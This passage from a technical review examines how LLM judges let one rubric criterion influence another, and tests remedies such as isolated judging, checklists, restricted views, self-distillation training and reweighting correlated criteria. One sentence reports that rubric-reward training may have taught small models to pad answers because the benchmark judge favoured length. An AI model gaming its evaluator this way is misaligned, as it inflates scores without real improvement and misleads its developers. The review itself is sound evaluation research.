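The choice also depends on what the developer does with the verdicts. Joint judging does little harm if the judge is strong, the texts are short, and the developer uses only the total scores to compare responses under one rubric with a fixed criterion order. Isolated judging is more useful when individual verdicts matter, as when a criterion has a pass mark or a developer wants to track factual errors across many answers.

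Developers can check which mode is more accurate on their own data with fairly little human labeling. If they run both modes on 500 responses with five criteria each, and the modes disagree as often as they did for Gemini, about 290 of the 2,500 verdicts will differ. People then need to judge only those 290 to find out which mode is right more often. They should judge one criterion at a time without seeing either verdict, and preferably different people should judge different criteria of the same response, so that their own halo effects don't bias the comparison.

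## Tests of other remedies

Besides judging each criterion separately, developers can change the judge's instructions, the criteria, the text the judge sees, the judge's training or the way they combine its verdicts. These remedies differ in which influences they could block:

| Remedy | Rest of the response | Surface features | Other criteria in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to consider only the criterion | If the judge complies | If the judge complies | If the judge complies |
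| A program instead of a judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Showing only the relevant passage | Yes | Partly | No |
| Rewriting the response in a plain style | No | Yes | No |
| Training on the judge's own isolated verdicts | No | No | Yes |
| Reweighting the verdicts | No | No | No |

Hu and colleagues measured leakage directly. Most of the other tests measured consistency or accuracy, and both can improve while leakage stays the same.

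### Instructions and self-checks

Hu and colleagues found that instructing the judge to rely only on the stated criterion made little difference, so they tried three more elaborate prompts. One had the judge list the problems relevant to the criterion and base its rating on them and their severity. Another had it write a preliminary evaluation, check whether this kept strictly to the criterion, and then write an improved version. The third added the definitions of other criteria, which could help the judge see which faults belong under those criteria instead. All three helped somewhat, but none had a consistently large effect.

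The self-check may have failed because the same model did the checking. If a model has a default way of evaluating text, it may not detect how that default affects its ratings, just as Nisbett and Wilson's students were unaware of what had influenced theirs.

Adding example ratings to the prompt did not help either. On SummEval, GPT-3.5's average correlation with human scores was 0.52 without examples, 0.37 with one example and 0.49 with five. Five examples improved agreement on fluency, from 0.41 to 0.47, but reduced it on coherence and consistency. Hu and colleagues suspect that the examples did not help because the model confuses the criteria with one another.

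Newer models may follow such instructions better. In *Not All Criteria Matter*, a paper on weighting criteria, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) give their judge one criterion per call and tell it to "judge only this local criterion, not overall response quality". They also tell it not to fail a criterion because another part of the task is weak, and to count partial satisfaction as a failure. The rule about weak parts is meant to stop them from lowering scores on other criteria, but the prompt has no matching rule against passing the claim about Sydney because the explanation of the tilt is good. Counting partial satisfaction as a failure makes the judge stricter in general, which can offset a halo's effect on the average score but leaves polished answers with an advantage over plain ones.

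Yang and colleagues did not compare this prompt with other wordings. A researcher could test the instruction by running the prompt with and without it on responses with one damaged quality. The instruction works if it makes the scores for the other qualities steadier and the score for the damaged quality still falls.

### Narrower questions

CheckEval (Lee et al., 2024) replaces broad ratings with a checklist. *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges* (2025) describes the method as starting from high-level criteria, breaking them into smaller ones, adding variety and filtering the result.

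Narrow yes/no questions could reduce leakage by leaving fewer verdicts in doubt. Suppose a judge passes a criterion when it puts the probability of a yes above 0.5, and polished writing adds 0.1 to that probability. The polish then changes a verdict only if the probability would otherwise have been between 0.4 and 0.5. Many probabilities will be near 0.5 for a criterion like "explains the seasons well", but nearly all will be close to 0 or 1 for "names the tilt of the Earth's axis", so polish can change few of those verdicts.

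Developers usually give reasons for using checklists that are unrelated to leakage between criteria. *AutoChecklist* (2026), which presents a software library for building checklists, says that yes/no items avoid the position bias of pairwise comparison and the subjectivity of numerical scales. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists do not always improve evaluation, although it used only one English dataset for pairwise comparison and one for direct scoring.

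Defining a broad criterion more precisely is not enough to prevent leakage. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 definitions ranging from little more than the criterion's name to a description of every score level. Scores for different criteria were more similar when the definitions had less detail. But when the researchers damaged the texts, more detailed definitions did not consistently reduce changes in scores that should have stayed the same.

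The way a developer writes the criteria also matters. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured how often GPT-4o chose the better of two responses on JudgeBench, a benchmark of difficult response pairs. Without a rubric, it was right 55.6 percent of the time. A rubric that a model wrote from the question alone lowered accuracy to 42.9 percent, while one written from the question and sample responses raised it to 66.8 percent. The researchers then had a model split every criterion that more than two of eight sample responses met, and discard near-duplicates. The average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20, and accuracy rose to 70.0 percent.

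These gains are evidence for careful decomposition, but Shen and colleagues did not measure leakage. Their method also discards criteria that favour the responses of a weaker model, Llama 3 8B, over those of GPT-4o. This could remove a good criterion, such as one about conciseness, if the weaker model is more concise. Scores on the remaining criteria would then correlate more strongly with general quality, and with one another, even under a judge with no halo effect.

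The survey by Chen and colleagues cites work in which detailed rubrics helped on reasoning tasks but worsened results on coding tasks when the rubrics included irrelevant criteria.

### Reference answers and programs

A reference answer should also leave fewer verdicts in doubt. This may be why Lin's exam graders looked unbiased, though Lin did not test whether leakage increased without the official answers.

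A program can check some criteria, such as whether a response contains commas. Using one removes leakage completely for those criteria, because polished writing does not affect the result.

Programs are suitable for checking formats, word counts, exact values and whether code passes a test. They work badly when the verdict depends on meaning. For example, a search for the word "tilt" would pass an answer that says Earth's tilt has nothing to do with the seasons.

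### Quotations and restricted views

A developer can require the judge to quote evidence from the response before it gives a verdict. This directs the judge to the relevant passage, and a program can confirm that the quotation appears in the response. For "contains no factual error", a careful judge would quote the sentence about Paris and Sydney, but a judge with a favourable impression of the answer might quote the accurate sentence about the tilt and pass the answer on that basis. Requiring a quotation also helps little with criteria that an answer fails by omission, such as whether it rejects the distance theory.

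*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) presents RULERS, a method for judges with fixed weights that combines evidence quoted from the text with structured evaluation and calibration. To find out what the quotation step contributes, a researcher has to remove it and keep everything else the same. Even then, higher accuracy with the step would not by itself show that it reduces leakage.

Giving the judge only the relevant passage is a stronger measure, because the rest of the answer cannot influence the score. For the factual criterion, one call could list the answer's six claims without assessing them, and six more could each check one claim. The call about Sydney would contain only "July is hot in Sydney", so the good explanation of the tilt could not affect the verdict.

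The main risk of checking claims separately is losing context. For example, the claim "that half gets longer days" makes no sense unless "that half" is replaced with "the northern half". The model that lists the claims could also omit a false one or correct it by accident, so the later calls would have no error to find. This approach does not work for criteria about the whole answer, such as coherence.

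A fair test would plant an error in both strong and weak answers and compare how often the judge catches it when shown the full answer and when shown only the claim containing the error. If leakage is the problem, showing only the claim should help most when the rest of the answer is strong. If it helps equally for strong and weak answers, the judge probably just finds errors more easily in short texts.

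### Removing style and adjusting for length

Rewriting every response in the same plain style before judging would remove most differences in tone and formatting. The rewriting model must not change the content, though, and a capable model might silently correct the claim about Sydney. A developer could check for this by planting known errors and counting how many survive the rewriting. The judge would still need to see the original response to score criteria about style.

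Another option is to adjust the scores for length afterwards. AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that compares a model's responses with reference answers, reports an ordinary win rate and a length-controlled one. Yang and colleagues used both after training three small models on rubric rewards, in which GPT-4.1-mini judged each criterion separately and every criterion had the same weight. These are the gains over the untrained versions, in percentage points:

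| Model | Gain in win rate | Gain in length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.5 | 1.6 |

Length control removed more than two-thirds of the gain for Qwen2.5-7B. This is consistent with training having taught the model to write longer answers, which the benchmark's judge favoured. But more complete answers are usually longer, so the adjustment may have removed some real improvement. It also came after training, so it could not stop the model from learning to pad its answers.

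### Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment

Training can make joint judging behave more like isolated judging. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* presents a method called Self-Anchored Rubric Alignment, which uses two copies of the same judge. The copy in training is the student. The other is the teacher, which changes much more slowly. After each training step,

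new teacher = 0.999 × old teacher + 0.001 × student

so after 100 steps, about 90 percent of the teacher still comes from its original weights.

The student evaluates a response on all the criteria together, writing an analysis and a verdict for each. A program splits this text by criterion. The teacher processes the student's analysis of one criterion with only that criterion in the prompt. At every word, both models assign a probability to each possible next word, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

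Suppose the student is analysing factuality and has written "The response provides". The student, which has all the criteria in its prompt, gives "no" a probability of 0.6 as the next word. The teacher, which has only the factuality criterion, gives it 0.2. Training lowers the student's probability towards 0.2, so the student becomes less likely to write that the response provides no evidence.

The training minimises a sum of two losses:

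Total loss = distillation loss + 0.4 × preservation loss

The distillation loss is the average difference between the student's and the teacher's probabilities over the words of the analyses. The preservation loss is the same average over the verdicts and formatting, except that the teacher also sees all the criteria. It helps the student keep the format and stay close to its earlier behaviour. The isolated prompt therefore influences the analysis directly and the verdict mostly through the analysis.

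During training, the researchers also shuffled the criteria and sometimes added unrelated ones. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which isolated and joint verdicts matched on every criterion, before and after training:

| Judge | HealthBench | ResearchQA | FLASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 22 → 34 | 22 → 59 | 41 → 52 |
| Qwen3-14B | 34 → 38 | 23 → 52 | 41 → 55 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36 → 36 | 25 → 42 | 41 → 59 |
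| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 → 18 | 12 → 34 | 24 → 41 |

On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B's agreement on individual criteria fell from 88.7 to 88.1 percent. The researchers suggest this happened because its agreement was already high and yes/no verdicts give a weaker training signal. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-14B rose from 87.4 to 90.3 percent. The test set had only about 50 conversations, so chance may account for some of the difference.

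The training generalized beyond the criteria of one dataset. After training on ResearchQA alone, Qwen3-14B's agreement between modes on FLASK rose from 72.2 to 82.0 percent. Qwen3-8B's ResearchQA scores also stopped diverging as rubrics grew, and the average difference was 0.08 points with either two or eight criteria in the prompt. But Qwen3-8B's joint replies on HealthBench became about 50 percent longer, which offsets part of the savings from joint judging.

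A simpler method gave similar consistency. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B to reproduce its isolated analyses and verdicts, joined into one reply. The two modes then matched completely on 54 percent of ResearchQA questions, compared with 52 percent for the self-anchored method. The self-anchored judge agreed with 92.5 percent of its original isolated scores, compared with 89.2 percent for the simpler method.

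### Consistency with a mistaken verdict

Greater consistency does not make the verdicts more accurate. As a partial check, the researchers measured how often each judge agreed with GPT-4.1 on HealthBench:

| Judge | Isolated verdicts, before → after | Joint verdicts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 72.9% → 70.6% | 77.3% → 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 80.1% → 80.6% | 79.5% → 80.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.0% → 82.3% | 81.5% → 81.9% |
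| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.2% → 70.0% | 72.6% → 75.5% |

The paper concludes that training preserved quality, but the agreement of Qwen3-8B's joint verdicts with GPT-4.1's fell by 4.2 points. Before training, Qwen3-8B's joint verdicts had agreed with GPT-4.1's more often than its isolated verdicts had, so by this measure it was trained to match its worse verdicts. The same was true of Llama, but its joint verdicts improved. The test set contained at most 500 verdicts, so 4.2 points is at most about 20 verdicts. GPT-4.1's verdicts may also be subject to a halo effect.

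The method cannot correct a halo that is present in the isolated verdicts. If the teacher passes the claim about Sydney because the rest of the answer is good, the student learns to pass it too. In the earlier notation, training does not remove any part of the shared error *h* that also occurs in isolated judging. A teacher given only the relevant passage would provide a better target, if the passage contained enough context.

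### Calibration on human labels

The remaining remedies are applied after the judge has scored. LLM-Rubric (Hashemi et al., 2024) calibrates a judge's scores on several criteria against human labels. Such calibration generally fits an equation that predicts the human score on one criterion from the judge's scores on all of them.

An equation fitted to human labels can undo a stable form of leakage. Suppose a judge scores accuracy correctly, but its grammar score equals the essay's true grammar score plus half the accuracy score. An essay that deserves 2 for grammar and 4 for accuracy then gets 4 for both. With enough accurate human labels, the fitted equation subtracts half the accuracy score from the grammar score, which gives the correct 2.

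The correction can only be as accurate as the human labels used to fit it. If the raters also let accuracy influence their grammar scores, and give this essay a 3 for grammar, the fitted equation subtracts only a quarter of the accuracy score and reproduces their halo effect. The correction also fails if the leakage varies unpredictably from one response to the next.

### Weights that discount correlated criteria

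With equal weights, a response can earn credit for the same quality more than once. In an example from Yang and colleagues about longer opening hours, one response explains both the benefits and the drawbacks, but a less informative one gets a higher total because its recommendation satisfies three overlapping criteria.

Shen and colleagues reduce the weight of correlated criteria. If *w* is the list of weights, *μ* measures how well each criterion identifies the better response, and *Σ* contains the variances and covariances of the criteria's errors, their upper limit on the probability of choosing the wrong response is

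exp[−½ × (*w*ᵀ*μ*)² / (*w*ᵀ*Σw*)]

The limit falls when the weighted criteria point more strongly to the better response, or when their combined errors vary less. Because *μ* is unknown without human labels, the researchers use weights proportional to *Σ*^(−1/2)**1**, where **1** is a vector of ones. This removes the correlations between criteria and weights the resulting independent components equally. The researchers estimate *Σ* from scores without human labels, which also contain real correlations between qualities, so the weights can discount qualities that truly occur together as well as correlated errors.

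To see the effect, take a rubric with two criteria, "names the tilt" and "contains no factual error", and add a near-copy of the first, "says that the Earth's axis leans". Suppose all three have the same variance, the two tilt items correlate at 0.9, and neither correlates with the factual one. The method gives each tilt item 29.6 percent of the weight and the factual item 40.8 percent. These are the totals for three answers with correct verdicts:

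| Answer | Verdicts | Equal weights | Discounted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: gives the tilt, wrong about Sydney | Yes, yes, no | 67 | 59 |
| B: omits the tilt, no errors | No, no, yes | 33 | 41 |
| C: gives the tilt, no errors | Yes, yes, yes | 100 | 100 |

If the tilt and factual accuracy counted equally, A and B would both score 50. Discounting reduces the gap between them from 33 points to 18, so it removes a little under half of the double counting.

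Suppose the judge rates A's explanation highly and, as a result, wrongly passes A on the factual criterion. A and C then have identical verdicts, so any set of weights gives them the same total. The verdicts no longer show that A is wrong about Sydney, and only rechecking the answer can reveal the error.

Discounting also doesn't correct a halo that raises every correlation by the same amount. If all the criteria have the same variance and every pair has the same correlation, discounting gives them equal weights, whether the correlation is 0.1 or 0.9. A criterion whose verdicts are mostly random gains weight, because random verdicts don't correlate with those on other criteria.

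On JudgeBench, the discounted weights raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 70.0 to 73.3 percent, a gain of about 12 of the 350 pairs. On PPE, a set of about 10,200 human preferences, accuracy rose from 71.2 to 73.7 percent. In an independent test of these weights, Yang and colleagues used the same criteria and verdicts for every weighting method, so only the weights could cause a difference. Accuracy rose on all six of their benchmarks, by 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points.

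Their own method raised it by 1.3 to 4.2 points. The method prompts a model to choose the more important of two criteria, repeats this for every pair in both orders, and calculates weights from the answers. Some of its advantage may come from tuning, because the researchers chose two of its settings separately for each benchmark. Both methods can make a total score more useful, but neither changes the verdicts on individual criteria.

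### Models of a rater's impression

A statistical model can also estimate the halo and separate it from quality. Ito and Kashima (2024) tried this with human crowdworkers in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*. The workers rated 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles on four specific criteria and overall quality. Some rated one criterion per task, and others rated all five together. Rating them together reduced the average variance among one worker's ratings of the same text from 0.54 to 0.34 for reviews and from 0.56 to 0.40 for profiles, which is consistent with a stronger halo.

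Their basic model predicts each rating from the text's general quality, its particular strength on the criterion, the worker's leniency and the criterion's usual level. The extended model adds an impression, a shift that applies to all of one worker's ratings of one text. If a worker rates a review two points higher than the others do on every criterion, the model can attribute much of the difference to the worker's impression rather than to the review's quality.

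The researchers used the average of 100 separate ratings as the correct score and tried to predict it from the ratings of five to ten workers who had rated all the criteria together. Adding the impression improved the estimates for reviews in 26 of 30 combinations of criterion and number of workers, but for profiles in only 17 of 30. A version that also assumed equal noise across criteria estimated general quality better than the basic model in 11 of 12 cases, though it often did worse on individual criteria. The method is therefore more dependable for estimating overall quality than for identifying a text's specific weaknesses.

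Applying this model to language-model judges would require several judges with different impressions, because it identifies an impression by comparing raters. It would still count a halo shared by every judge as quality, as in the audit by Sunkavalli, and repeated runs of one judge would probably share the same impression.
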